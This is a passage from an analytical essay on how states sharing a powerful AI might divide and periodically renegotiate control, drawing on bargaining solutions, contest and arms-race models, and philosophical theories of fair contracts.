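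Under equal sacrifice, unarmed peace over a shared AI would require each party to be at least as well off with half of the AI and the other's cooperation as with the whole AI alone. This might hold if one party supplied the chips and the other the electricity, and neither could replace what the other supplied. The condition is hard to meet for two large economies that are each trying to become independent of the other. Garfinkel and Syropoulos also cautioned that their model covers a single negotiation. If the countries must bargain again later, a war that permanently removes the rival may become attractive.

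### Rules that pay for harm, and one that mostly doesn't

All of these models treat strength as one quantity that helps its owner and hurts the rival. Another line of work separates the two effects by starting from a list of everything each party could do. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011) splits any game between two parties into a part in which they compete and a part in which they cooperate. If $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the payoffs from some outcome, then

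$$(u_A, u_B) = \left(\frac{u_A-u_B}{2}, \frac{u_B-u_A}{2}\right) + \left(\frac{u_A+u_B}{2}, \frac{u_A+u_B}{2}\right)$$

The "CoCo value", short for cooperative-competitive, splits a game into a competitive part, where whatever A wins B loses, and a cooperative part, where both always get the same. It gives each party what it would get from playing the competitive part as well as it can, plus half of the largest total the two could produce together.

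The paper's own example has these payoffs, with A's listed first:

| | B plays left | B plays right |
|---|---|---|
| A plays top | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| A plays bottom | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

The largest total payoff is 680, at bottom left, so each party gets 340 from the cooperative part. In the competitive part, A plays bottom and B plays right, where A's payoff is 200 higher than B's. Half of that difference, 100, is added to A's share and subtracted from B's, so A gets 440 and B gets 240. To carry this out, they play bottom left and A pays B 160.

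This is Nash's threat game with money added. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2013) showed that when two fully informed parties can freely transfer value, all the major solutions in which they choose their threats, including those of Nash, Harsanyi, Raiffa and Selten, give the same answer. *Cooperative strategic games* (2021) builds on Nash's idea to define a value for any number of players, which matches the CoCo value when there are two.

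The CoCo value rewards a party for finding better ways to hurt the other. Suppose B acquires a device that can destroy 100 of A's payoff without reducing B's own. B never uses it, but the competitive part shifts by 50 in B's favor, and the payoffs become 390 and 290. B would therefore give up as much as 50 of its payoff to get a device that produces nothing. Even a device that also damaged its owner would be worth having, as long as it damaged the other party more.

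The pseudonymous researcher Diffractor proposed the ROSE value as a replacement, in a series of posts called *Unifying Bargaining*. For two parties, the idea is to toss a coin to decide who moves first, and to assume that the second mover does what is best for itself unless the first compensates it for doing something else.

If A moves first in the example, it plays bottom. B would get 100 by responding with right, so A pays it just enough to play left instead. A ends up with 580 and B with 100. If B moves first, it plays right. A would get 300 by responding with bottom. B could pay A to play top instead, where the total is 440, and keep 140. A then offers to go to the outcome with the highest total, where B still gets 140 and A keeps the remaining 540. Averaged over the coin toss, A gets 560 and B gets 120.

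Using the device no longer changes B's payoff. If B moves first and uses it, A's best response is worth 100 less to A, so B can give A 100 less to cooperate. But the total they can produce also falls by 100, so B still gets 140.

To provide this protection, the ROSE value breaks a principle behind the CoCo value, that having more options should always help a party. It also gives a party little reward for cooperation that requires only a small sacrifice. For example, B gives up only 20 by playing left instead of right, while A gains 300. A pays B 160 for this under the CoCo value, but only 40 under the ROSE value.

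For a reset, the more important limitation is that the ROSE value still rewards a party for doing better on its own, although it doesn't reward the power to harm. If B's payoff at bottom right rises from 100 to 150, so that B does better on its own, its ROSE value rises by 30 and its CoCo value by 25. A rule of this kind would remove much of the reason to cut off a rival's chips but would reward a separate AI program at least as much as before.

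For three or more parties, Diffractor first tried the obvious extension, the Shapley value. This standard method adds the parties to a coalition in random order and gives each the value its arrival adds. It failed in a test case where several people share a house with a bomb, which counts as a party. The bomb gets 0 if it explodes and −1 if it doesn't, unless somebody gives it a dollar. The method awarded the bomb only slightly more than −1, because nearly every coalition was worse off for having to pay it. The bomb would reject this deal, since it can guarantee itself 0 by exploding. The final version of the ROSE value (Random-Order Surplus Extraction) also puts the parties in random order, but lets each one extract surplus from those after it. Diffractor proved that every party then gets at least what it can guarantee on its own, but didn't find an efficient way to calculate the value for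 many parties.

The ROSE value also doesn't stop conditional threats, as its author acknowledged. The device in the example does the same damage whatever A chooses. If B could instead damage only those choices of A's that were bad for B, B would still gain. The gain depends on how much B gets out of the threat, and no longer on how much A would suffer, so there is less reason to build increasingly destructive weapons. But if both parties became very good at such threats, the result would resemble a coin toss over who gets everything it wants. Threats at a reset would usually be conditional, since a government that threatens to cut off chip supplies normally says it won't if the other side signs.

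### Giving power less weight

A simpler remedy, whatever one thinks about whether threats ought to count morally, is to write a power weight w below 1 into the agreement and keep the rest of each share fixed at one half. In the contest with settlement, A then receives

$$w\left[(1-d)\,p_A V + \frac{dV}{2}\right] + (1-w)\frac{V}{2}$$

Each unit of arming now brings in only w times as much as before, so two equal parties each spend $w(1-d)mV/4$ before a single reset. With a prize of $V = 100$, $d = 0.4$ and $m = 1$, each spends 15 when $w = 1$, 7.5 when $w = 0.5$ and 3 when $w = 0.2$.

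The power weight can reduce arming as a gentler bargaining rule does, and it is easier to write into a treaty. In the example with diminishing returns, equal sacrifice reduced each party's arming from 25 to 14. Splitting the surplus with a power weight of 0.58 would achieve the same reduction without anyone having to work out each party's ideal payoff. The power weight also reduces arming when the prize is freely transferable, where the choice between the three rules makes no difference.

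The main objection is that the parties can't ignore power just by agreeing to. A party will leave if it is offered less than its outside option, and a lower w makes such an offer more likely. If A is certain to win a fight and d is 0.4, A's outside option is 60. A fixed half is worth 50, so A leaves.

But a large breakdown loss leaves room for a w well below 1. If w is 1, the rule gives A 80, which is 20 more than it needs to stay. A power weight of one third gives it exactly 60. In general, even a party that is certain to win a fight has no reason to leave as long as

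$$w \ge \frac{1-2d}{1-d}$$

For a prize of 100 and an m of 1, this is how far w can fall, and how much arming remains:

| Breakdown loss d | Smallest safe w | Total arming at that w | Total arming at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 40 | 45 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 10 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

If a breakdown would destroy at least half the value, the parties can split it equally regardless of power, because even a party certain to win would end up with no more than half. The division has to follow power almost fully if a breakdown would destroy only a tenth, and most of the waste from building up threats then remains.

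The lower weight also makes resets easier to justify. With a breakdown loss of 0.4 and w at one third, a reset is worth its waste if the chance of a large shift in power is above 25 percent, compared with 75 percent under the higher weight. The new shares would still prevent a breakdown if A's outside option grew to 55 and B's shrank to 5, since the formula would give A 58.

This reply assumes that a strong party can only accept the formula or leave. It could also stay and demand new talks about the formula itself, where an equal split of the surplus would give it 80 instead of 60. To prevent that, the formula's shares would have to take effect automatically, without anyone's consent. The strong party could then threaten only to leave, and that threat would not be credible, because leaving would give it no more than staying. This is the outside option principle again, and it depends on the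 new shares taking effect. If a party can block the update by refusing to cooperate, the power weight returns to 1 regardless of the treaty's terms.

The parties can also change d. If both build separate AI programs and d falls from 0.4 to 0.1, a treaty with the power weight w at one third is no longer safe. The parties would have to raise w to 0.89, and total arming would rise from 10 to 40. A treaty that relies on a low power weight therefore probably also needs to limit separate programs, or keep both sides dependent on the joint one in some other way.

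### Mediation when arming is secret

A formula based on outside options requires the parties to know each other's strength. If they arm in secret, how they exchange information before a deal also affects how much they arm. Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2019), in *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization*, found that talks between the parties can increase arming, while a mediator who keeps confidences can reduce it.

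In one model, two parties dispute a prize, and each secretly decides whether to pay to become strong. Both then make demands at the same time, and they go to war if the demands add up to more than the prize. Suppose the prize is worth 100, war reduces it to 80, a strong party beats a weak one 90 percent of the time, and becoming strong costs 16. A strong party expects 72 from fighting a weak one, so it demands 72, and a weak party demands 28. Two strong parties therefore go to war. In equilibrium, each party becomes strong with 60 percent probability, so war occurs 36 percent of the time.

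If the parties can talk before they make their demands, two strong parties can find out that they are both strong and will sometimes agree on an even split, so there are fewer wars for any given amount of arming. But the risk of meeting another strong party was the only thing that discouraged arming, so more parties arm. Arming stops being the better choice only when a strong party again faces at least a 60 percent chance of war. By then more than 60 percent of parties are strong, and wars are more common than they were without talks.

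A mediator hears from each party in private and then proposes a deal. When a strong party faces a weak one, the mediator sometimes proposes an even split. The strong party accepts because it can't tell whether its opponent is strong too. To discourage weak parties from pretending to be strong, the mediator sometimes gives up when both say they are strong, and war follows. Weak parties do better than they would in direct talks, and strong parties get only what they would expect from fighting, so becoming strong is less attractive. In the numerical example, the probability of arming falls from 60 to 55 percent and the probability of war from 36 to 27 percent. The combined losses from arming and war fall from about 26 to 23.

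Meirowitz and colleagues proved that no institution lacking both inside information and money of its own could do better, even if its mandate included discouraging arming. The same limit applies to a low power weight. A strong party will reject anything worth less to it than a war, so a mediator can remove only the part of that party's reward that exceeds what war is worth to it.

The improvement is modest and depends on a mediator who will actually walk away. In the numerical case, the mediator must abandon 92 percent of the meetings between two strong parties. Meirowitz and colleagues interviewed an experienced mediator, Gianluca Esposito of the Council of Europe, who confirmed that a credible threat to quit matters in practice. Their results also hold if there is a small chance that the mediator can't quit or that the parties resume talks alone. But it is hard to imagine a mediator walking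 away from nine in ten such meetings when that would mean a fight over a powerful AI. The result as stated also covers only a middle range of arming costs, about 15.1 to 16.8 in this case.

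## Models of repeated resets and arms races

Tullock's contest models a single reset. Under a treaty with periodic resets, the parties renegotiate repeatedly, and their total spending depends on the time between resets and on how long a gain made at one reset lasts.

### The reset interval

As an illustration, suppose that a shared AI produces services worth 5 a year forever. At 5 percent interest, that stream is worth 100 today. Two equal parties agree on their shares at the founding and reset them every T years. They arm just before each reset, and the arms lose their value right afterward. A reset then decides only who controls the AI for the next T years. At the time of the reset, that control is worth

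$$100\,(1-e^{-rT})$$

where r is the interest rate. If T is 10, the prize is 39. Two equal parties in Tullock's contest together spend m/2 of the prize, so with a decisiveness m of 1 they spend about 20 before each reset.

If the parties arm for the founding bargain as well as for each reset, the interval T between resets doesn't affect their total spending on arming. A longer interval puts more at stake each time but makes resets rarer, and the two effects cancel exactly. The parties spend m/2 of the value of the first T years, then m/2 of the value of each following period of T years. Discounted to the founding, their total spending is m/2 of the value of everything the AI will ever produce. If that value is 100 and m is 1, they spend 50, whether T is one year or fifty. Fixing the shares forever doesn't reduce the total either, because the parties then spend the whole 50 before the founding.

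Aidt and Hillman (2008), in *Enduring Rents*, proved a general version of this result for political privileges, such as a protected monopoly, that the winner may later have to compete for again. The safer the privilege, the more the contenders spend on each contest, but the fewer contests there are. If each contest uses up the full value of what is at stake, the contests together use up the privilege's full present value, however safe it is. Safety affects only who pays, because a permanent privilege puts the whole cost on the generation that creates it, while frequent contests spread the cost over later generations.

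The founding of a shared AI need not be a contest, though. States might join with the armies and AI companies they already have, which they built for other reasons. The first T years then involve no extra arming, and the total waste, as a fraction of the AI's value, is

$$\frac{m}{2}\,e^{-rT}$$

With m = 1 and an interest rate of 5 percent, this comes to 39 percent for resets every five years, 30 percent for every ten and 18 percent for every twenty. If the parties settle each time, and a breakdown would destroy 40 percent of what is at stake, the figures are 23, 18 and 11 percent. Longer intervals now reduce the waste, and permanent shares would remove it. The case for a long interval therefore depends on whether the parties foresee the founding, and a treaty that takes ten years to negotiate gives them all time to arm for it.

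The cancellation also requires spending to rise in proportion to the prize. Aidt and Hillman cite work by Gürtler on contract length, which implies that contracts should be short if spending rises faster than the prize and long if it rises more slowly. Hirshleifer's difference form, in which the outcome depends on the gap between the two sides' arms, gives an extreme example of spending that rises faster. Suppose a lead of 10 in arming raises a party's chance of winning from 50 to 73 percent. With ten-year resets, the first unit of arming would bring in 0.98 and cost 1, so neither party arms. With twenty-year resets, the prize is 63 and the first unit brings in 1.6, so at least one party arms. Frequent resets with small stakes would then waste less. Nobody has measured which formula fits a struggle over AI, so adjusting the interval alone is a weak way to control the waste.

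### Carrying over part of the old share

Changing shares more gradually also lowers the stakes. Suppose the power weight w is 0.5, so each new share is half the old share plus half the share that current strength alone would give. With ten-year resets, this cuts the waste from 30 to 22 percent rather than halving it, because a gain at one reset partly carries over to the next.

A party that arms enough to win 10 extra points in a full reset now gets 5. But it keeps 2.5 of those at the next reset, 1.25 at the one after that, and so on. At 5 percent interest, the later gains raise the value of the first 5 points to about 7.2, so the incentive to arm falls by 28 percent and not by 50. In general, the waste is

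$$\frac{m}{2}\cdot\frac{w\,e^{-rT}}{1-(1-w)\,e^{-rT}}$$

The alternative is to tie the other half of each share to a fixed split of 50–50. A gain then disappears at the next reset unless the party arms for it again, and the waste does fall by half. With m at 1, the waste as a percentage of the AI's value is:

| Reset interval | Full reset | Half of the old share carried over | Half of each share fixed at 50–50 |
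|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 39 | 32 | 19 |
| 10 years | 30 | 22 | 15 |
| 20 years | 18 | 11 | 9 |

Carry-over works worst when resets are frequent, because the later gains arrive sooner. If the parties also arm for the founding, carrying over old shares saves nothing, because the founding shares last longer and the parties spend more to improve them. Total spending is then again m/2 of the AI's value. The fixed split avoids this problem for every reset after the founding, but it also prevents the shares from ever fully adjusting to a lasting change in power.

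### Durable arms and uncertain dates

Chips go out of date within a few years, but a party can use power plants, shipyards and trained engineers through several resets. If arms last forever, a party that buys strength before the first reset can use it at every later one, so it compares the cost with its gains from all of them. With ten-year resets and m at 1, each party then buys 25 units before the first reset and nothing after that. If arms last for only one reset, each buys about 10 units every ten years. Both patterns cost the two parties 30 in total, discounted to the founding.

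*Multi-period rent-seeking contests with carryover* (Schmitt, Shupp and colleagues, 2004) derives the same pattern for contests in which effort also improves a player's chances in later rounds. Players shift effort to the early rounds, but their total effort stays the same.

Durability still matters because it leaves the parties with two and a half times as many arms at the first reset, which is worse if the danger comes from the size of the build-up and not from its cost. It also makes the spending harder to undo. If arms wear out quickly, a treaty amendment that cancels all later resets saves everything the parties would have spent on those resets, but money already spent on durable arms is gone. Aidt and Hillman make this point about monopolies, where abolishing a fully protected privilege cannot recover what people spent to win it.

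A treaty could also leave the dates of the resets uncertain, in the hope that nobody will know when to arm. In the same model, if each year has a 10 percent chance of a reset, resets come every ten years on average, but the parties waste 33 percent of the AI's value, slightly more than with fixed dates. The waste is greater because some resets come early, and the parties give more weight to earlier losses. If resets come without warning, the parties have to stay armed all the time. They waste less each year than they would on a last-minute build-up, but over the years this adds up to the same 33 percent.

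Doubts about whether the treaty will hold don't reduce the waste either. In one extension, Aidt and Hillman assume the contenders don't know whether a government intends to keep its promise of a permanent privilege. The contenders spend less at first and more later if the promise turns out to be false, but the total is the same. States that doubt a treaty will hold would probably respond the same way to shares it fixes "forever".

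### Richardson's equations

The parties in these models calculate what each unit of arms will bring them at the next reset. An older theory leaves out the calculation. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who drove ambulances in the First World War, described an arms race as two sides that react to each other's weapons. If x and y are their levels of arms, then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ky - \alpha x + g, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = lx - \beta y + h$$

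Each side builds faster the more the other has (k and l, Richardson's "defense coefficients"), and slower the more it already has itself, because arms are expensive and tiring to keep up (α and β). The constants g and h stand for grievances, and are negative for a side that is content. The arms of both sides settle at a fixed level if

$$\alpha\beta > kl$$

which means that fatigue outweighs the reaction to the rival. For example, if α and β are 1, k and l are 0.5, and both grievances are 10, each side ends up with 20. If k and l rise to 1.2, no such resting point exists and both sides' arms grow without limit.

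*Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, points out that two sides that are both content can still end up racing if the product of their reaction strengths, kl, is larger than the product of their fatigue, αβ. Richardson suspected that much of what people blamed on aggression was defensiveness. Adding a third side can also make a stable situation unstable. If each side reacts to a rival's arms with a strength of 0.6 and has a fatigue of 1, any two of them reach a stable level of arms. With three such sides, each reacts to two rivals with a combined strength of 1.2, and their arms keep growing. A shared AI with three owners could therefore be unstable even if each pair would be stable alone.

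Richardson tested the equations on the defense budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary before 1914. Their total rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. When he plotted each year's increase against the total, the points fell almost on a straight line, on which the increase was zero at a total of £195 million. Spending above that level roughly doubled every year, from £4 million to £94 million. He interpreted the £195 million as the amount of spending that good will between the two alliances could just offset.

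The fit is striking, but it rests on only four data points. In *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, Smith (2020) found only limited support for stable equations of this kind in later data on military spending. India and Pakistan seemed to follow them from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both countries became nuclear powers. A steady rise in spending on both sides also doesn't prove that they are reacting to each other, since each could be responding to its own arms industry or to a third country.

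Richardson wrote that his equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They include neither a prize to be won nor a date for the reset. In a contest model with short-lived arms, canceling a reset immediately ends the arming for it, because there is nothing left to win. In Richardson's model, by contrast, each side responds to the weapons that already exist. A temporary increase in the grievance terms, g and h, can represent an approaching reset. In the stable example, if g and h rise from 10 to 15, both sides' arms climb toward 30, and once the reset is over, half of the excess disappears every 1.4 years. In an unstable race, the same increase could start a build-up that continues long after the parties have agreed on new shares.

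The two approaches overlap more than this contrast suggests, since Smith notes that Michael Intriligator derived equations like Richardson's from the best strategies for a nuclear war. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) adapts this kind of model to a race between offensive and defensive AI capabilities, which either stays contained or escalates out of control depending on where the two sides start. The model holds each side's policy constant, so it is closer to Richardson's equations than to models of calculated choice. For resets, the contest models seem the better guide to spending when the date is known, and Richardson's equations are mainly a warning that the two sides may keep arming after the reason for it is gone.

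### One war or endless bargaining

The interval model assumed that a party with a bad result at one reset can try again at the next, but a real collapse of the talks could be final. Suppose the AI is worth 100 and that, if the talks fail, the parties fight over it once, the fight destroys 40, and the winner keeps the remaining 60 forever without arming again. At each reset, the parties are then threatening a fight over the AI's entire future value, even though the deal lasts only T years. By the one-reset formula, they spend a combined 30 on arming at every reset, no matter how soon the next one is.

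With resets every twenty years, the future arming that the parties expect after each deal costs 17 in present value, less than the 40 a fight would destroy, so they keep settling. With resets every ten years, it costs 46, so a single fight would cost less than continuing to settle. The two costs are equal when resets are about 11 years apart at 5 percent interest. At 3 percent, that interval rises to about 19 years because the parties give more weight to future arming.

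Garfinkel and Skaperdas made the argument behind this calculation in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (2000). In their model, both sides know everything about each other and could settle every dispute, but they can't commit to future divisions, so they must arm for each new one. A war may permanently weaken the loser and spare the winner this repeated arming. Settlement is more likely when war is very destructive and when the parties care little about the future. This is the opposite of the familiar idea in game theory that repeated dealings usually make cooperation easier for patient players.

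*Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) models two countries that choose new levels of arms every period, observe each other's forces, and then decide whether to attack. If war costs little enough, even evenly matched countries attack to avoid the future costs of arming. If war is extremely costly, they never fight. At intermediate costs, lasting peace is generally impossible, because if both countries kept matching forces and never fought, one could save money by trimming its forces slightly without inviting an attack. The countries instead choose their arms at random. Some levels leave a country open to attack, others lead it to attack, and a middle level serves only to deter.

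In an earlier model by Robert Powell, countries take turns adjusting their forces, each after seeing the other's, and the result is permanent peace. Jackson and Morelli trace the difference to whether a country can still change some part of its forces while its rival is responding to them. A fixed reset date, for which everybody arms at the same time, looks more like their model than Powell's. If the parties had to declare their forces in turn, with inspections and no later additions, they might get closer to Powell's result. In Jackson and Morelli's model, better chances of a settlement make peace more likely, but countries may also arm more to improve their bargaining position, and everyone can end up worse off.

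### Why equal parties are the hardest case

Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2025), in *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace*, added repeated settlement to a model of arming and trade much like their earlier one. If the two countries settle, they divide the disputed resource in proportion to their arms for one period, then have to arm and negotiate again. If they fight in the first period, the winner takes whatever survives the war, for both periods, and never has to arm again, but trade ends.

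Suppose two equal countries gain nothing from trade and value both periods equally. If they settle, each puts half of its resources into arms in both periods. If they both expect a war, each puts everything into arms in the first period and nothing in the second. Total arms spending is the same in both cases, as in the interval model, so settlement is better for both countries if war destroys anything.

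But peace must also withstand a surprise attack. Suppose each country holds 50 of a total resource of 100 per period. Under a settlement, each puts 25 into arms and keeps 25, as in the guns-versus-butter model. The paper's equations imply that if one country secretly builds 46 units of arms instead and attacks, it wins with a probability of 65 percent. Its payoff rises from 25 to an average of 42 per period, before counting any destruction. Peace is therefore safe only if war would destroy at least 40 percent of the resource. If the second period comes ten years later and the countries discount it at 5 percent a year, the requirement falls to 32 percent, and with a gap of twenty years to 24 percent. A surprise attack is less tempting when renegotiation is further away, because there is less future arming to avoid.

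Gains from trade make peace easier to keep. Equal countries that settle put 40 percent of their resources into arms if the elasticity of substitution is 3, and 33 percent if it is 2. If the elasticity is 2 or below, peace without arms is also possible when the countries are similar enough in size. But if war is only moderately destructive and the gains from trade are small, equality becomes an obstacle to peace.

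Total arming is highest when the countries are evenly matched. Without trade, they put 50 of their combined 100 into arms as long as the poorer country can match the richer one's arming. If one holds 90 and the other 10, the total falls to 32, because the richer country needs only 22 to respond to the poorer one's 10. Fighting once therefore saves equal rivals the most future arming. Garfinkel and Syropoulos find that under these conditions, armed peace is stable only if the countries are sufficiently unequal, even where equal countries would both do better by settling.

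This seems to contradict Schaller and Skaperdas's model, in which a large gap in strength could make the stronger side prefer to fight. The difference is probably due to the division rule. In their model the stronger side received only half of the surplus from a deal, while here the division depends entirely on arms, so the stronger country gets most of what it could win. For two nearly equal AI powers, the main danger would be a long series of expensive resets that a single victory could end.

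How much this matters depends on how final a victory would be. Garfinkel and Syropoulos assume that the loser of a war never returns and that trade never resumes, and they call these assumptions extreme. Wars between states rarely end that way. A country that took sole control of a very capable AI might come closer to that outcome than past victors did, which would strengthen the temptation.

### Shares that create later power

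A larger share can also strengthen its holder's threats at the next reset, if the holder uses it to direct more of the shared AI's work to its own industry and defense. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, studied this problem for territory. In each period, state A proposes a division of the land. State B either accepts or goes to war, and the winner takes all the land. B's chance of winning depends on how much land it held in the previous period.

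Fearon proved that A and B never fight if A can make its demands as small as it likes and a little more land never makes A suddenly much stronger. This holds even though A can't promise not to come back for more, which gives B a reason to fight at once. A demands the most that B would give up rather than fight. Thomas Schelling called this strategy "salami tactics".

Suppose the land is worth 100 in total, a war would cost B 10, each period lasts ten years, and interest is 5 percent. If a state's chance of winning equals its fraction of the land, A takes 3.9 percent of the land each period, because giving in lets B put off the cost of war for ten years, and that delay is worth 3.9. Starting from an equal division, A takes all the land in 13 periods.

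The outcome changes with the effect of land on strength. Fearon's formulas give A the following percentages of the land when the two states start with half each:

| If a state gains 10 points of land, its chance of winning rises by | A's land after 1 period | After 5 periods | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 56 | 66 | 70 |
| 10 points | 54 | 70 | 100, after 13 periods |
| 20 points | 52 | 70 | 100, after 7 periods |

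In the first case, B's strength falls more slowly than its land, so B becomes less willing to give way and the division settles at the same point from almost any start. In the last case, each concession makes B much weaker and the next concession larger, so the starting point determines the outcome. If A began with less than 40 percent, it would give up land each period until it had almost nothing, even though it makes all the proposals. Fearon showed that these patterns depend little on who makes the offers, provided that either state can choose war in every period and that the land keeps moving in one direction.

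In Fearon's model, states don't choose how much to arm. If they did, they would probably arm most heavily before the first resets, when a small gain has the longest time to grow. The model also suggests that parties sharing an AI could protect themselves by limiting how much a party's share adds to its strength, for example by keeping the AI out of weapons work and giving all parties equal access to its research. The share would then matter less to the next bargain, and an early lead would be less likely to grow into complete control.

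The peaceful result fails when power shifts suddenly. In Fearon's example, a state that gains a foothold across a river or mountain range may suddenly become much stronger, and the other state may prefer to fight before that happens. Baliga and Sjöström (2013), in *Bargaining and War*, conclude from a version of Fearon's model that the inability to make binding promises doesn't cause war by itself if both sides are fully informed and can compensate each other freely. War becomes possible if even a small concession shifts the balance of power dramatically, or if the weaker side can't give the stronger one enough to satisfy it.

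The goals of a shared AI can change in small steps, such as moving one party's share from 50 to 51 percent. Custody of the trained model or the main data center is harder to divide, so a reset that transferred either one would be more like crossing the river than giving up another slice of land.

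## What periodic revision gains in fairness and stability

The parties might accept periodic renegotiation, even though they build up threats before each one, for three reasons. The founding bargain may have been unjust, for example because one state signed it while deep in debt. Populations, needs and contributions change, so shares that were fair at the start may not stay fair. Or a party may become so strong that it would do better alone, and will leave unless its share rises.

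Shares need to follow outside options only to keep a strong party from leaving. To correct an unjust founding, the parties need only one revision, based on a standard of justice that doesn't depend on strength. A reset based on power could make the injustice worse, since the state that dictated the first terms has probably used its larger share to grow stronger. A formula in the treaty can adjust shares for population without bargaining. If A's people grow from 50 to 60 percent of the total, A's share rises to 60 percent. Contribution is harder to handle, because a party could build capacity just to earn a larger share. But if the treaty counts only the chips and electricity that a party delivers to the joint AI, competition for shares at least gives the joint AI more resources.

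Anyone who defends power-based resets as fair therefore has to claim that strength is itself a reason for a party to get more.

### The pianist and the trumpeter

Richard Braithwaite, a Cambridge philosopher, applied game theory to a question of fairness in a 1954 lecture, published the next year as *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*. Luke, a pianist, and Matthew, a trumpeter, live in adjoining flats and must divide the evenings between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) gives their preferences, which look like this on a scale from 0 to 100:

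| | Luke | Matthew |
|---|---|---|
| Only Luke plays | 100 | 22 |
| Only Matthew plays | 50 | 100 |
| Neither plays | 17 | 0 |
| Both play | 0 | 11 |

Braithwaite first needed a common unit for the two men's scores. *Review of Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (Suppes, 1958) explains that Braithwaite imagined each man switching from the strategy that best protects himself to the one that best limits the other man, while the other man stays cautious. He assumed both would gain equally from this switch, which makes each of Matthew's points worth 1.2 of Luke's.

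Next, Braithwaite treated the gap between their scores as the stake in a purely competitive game. Both men then play every evening, because stopping would shift the gap in the other man's favor, and Matthew ends up 13 points ahead. Finally, the two cooperate to raise both scores as far as they can while keeping that gap. Matthew gets 26 of every 43 evenings and Luke gets 17. Each gains 70 points over the threat point of constant noise, so the scheme splits the surplus equally.

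Suppes doubted that the two men would accept the common unit, because Braithwaite defended it almost entirely with geometry. If one point counted the same for both men, Luke would get 30 percent of the evenings instead of 40. Two states would also have to agree on a common unit before they could say that they had gained equally from a shared AI.

Rawls made a more basic objection in *Justice as Fairness* (1958). Matthew gets nine more evenings than Luke only because he minds the noise less. If Matthew were a drummer who didn't care whether Luke played, the scheme would let him play as often as he liked. "To each according to his threat advantage is hardly the principle of fairness," Rawls wrote. A different bargaining formula doesn't solve this, since the three influential solutions compared in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy all favor Matthew when they start from the same threat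 point.

Rawls wanted the parties to begin by agreeing on principles for judging complaints, knowing that these would also bind them in future circumstances they can't foresee. He compared this to designing a practice in which one's enemy will assign one's place, and he said the parties could be nations. A treaty that sets the division rule for a reset thirty years away comes fairly close to this situation, but a treaty for a reset in three years is less close because each state already has a good idea of who will be ahead.

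Rawls later added that a fair agreement must remove the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time (quoted in Otsuka 2025, *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*). A founding bargain between the leading AI power and its followers would be unlikely to pass that test. But Rawls accepted that game theory may describe how self-interested people behave, so his argument doesn't show that a strong party would agree to fair terms.

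### Buchanan's contract and Gauthier's reply

In the chapter *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo* of *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), the economist James Buchanan asked why anyone would keep to a contract that other people made long ago. The heirs of those who made it may not feel bound by a promise, as the original parties may have. They compare what they have with what they could expect from a new negotiation. The larger the gap, the more people break the rules, and the community must either spend more on enforcement or renegotiate. Governments that inherit a treaty are in much the same position as these heirs.

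In Buchanan's example, A would have 10 and B would have 2 without an agreement, after subtracting the resources each uses for attack and defense. They agree to disarm and each gains 5, so A has 15 and B has 7. Later, A comes to believe that a return to anarchy would leave each of them with 6. A may then willingly accept 13 for itself and 9 for B to make its position safer.

An equal split of the surplus from the new threat point would give each party 11, so A gives up only half of what it would lose in a full reset. B had no reason to leave, since anarchy would have cut its payoff from 7 to 6. Buchanan worried that B would start violating the agreement, which two parties can enforce only by threatening to return to anarchy.

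Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, rejected anarchy as the starting point for bargaining. According to Torek (1994), in *Liberties, Not Rights*, Gauthier called the threat of returning to anarchy unreal because nobody would benefit. This holds in Buchanan's numerical example, where A would lose 9 and B would lose 1. Gauthier also argued that rewarding a successful predator invites others to use coercion to prepare for bargaining, which is the same problem as the incentive to build up threats before an AI's goals are renegotiated.

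Gauthier therefore wanted to remove all gains from coercion before the bargaining starts. Under his "proviso", nobody may improve their own position by making someone else worse off, except to avoid a loss of their own. Better and worse are measured against what would happen if the other party didn't exist. Someone who dumps waste in a river harms the people downstream, but doesn't violate the proviso, because the dumper would be no worse off if those people weren't there. Lehning, in *Right Constraints?*, quotes Gauthier's view that "fair procedures yield an impartial outcome only from an impartial initial position".

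### A party that armed only for the reset

These positions differ most clearly over a party that builds up its strength purely to get a better deal. Suppose Matthew spends a month training himself to bear the noise, until he values an evening when both play at 22 instead of 11. If the common unit stays the same, Luke gets 13 evenings instead of 17. In Braithwaite's scheme, Matthew's reason for training makes no difference.

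Buchanan would also count the new weapons, because they affect what would happen in anarchy. But the contract in his example is a disarmament agreement, so he would say that a party that arms for a reset violates it. He also held that people must judge existing arrangements as if they were legitimate, whatever their history, so a party that cheats early enough still benefits. For the same reason, his theory offers little to a party that was wronged at the founding, unless it has since become strong.

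Parties in Rawls's original position would probably reject a rule that rewards arming, since any of them might turn out to be the weaker one and all would pay for the weapons. They might still give a strong party just enough to keep it in the agreement, if a collapse would leave the weak party worse off too. Rawls allows inequalities that benefit everyone, but he had in mind incentives for better work. Giving a party more to keep it from leaving is harder to defend.

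Gauthier's proviso rules out an army built to seize the data centers, since A would gain through B's loss. It also seems to rule out pressure on other countries to stop selling B chips. But A may refuse to sell its own chips to B, because B wouldn't have those if A didn't exist. A may also build a separate AI program, since it would be worth just as much to A without B. Like the ROSE value, the proviso removes most of the reward for harming a rival but keeps the reward for preparing to manage without one.

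Torek argues that the proviso protects property less than Gauthier thought. If one farmer takes the best land and leaves another with worse land, the second may take part of the first one's crop, because this only restores what the second would have had if the first didn't exist. By this reasoning, if A buys most of the world's AI chips for its own program, B has a claim to some of the output, so A can't treat the whole program as its own when it bargains.

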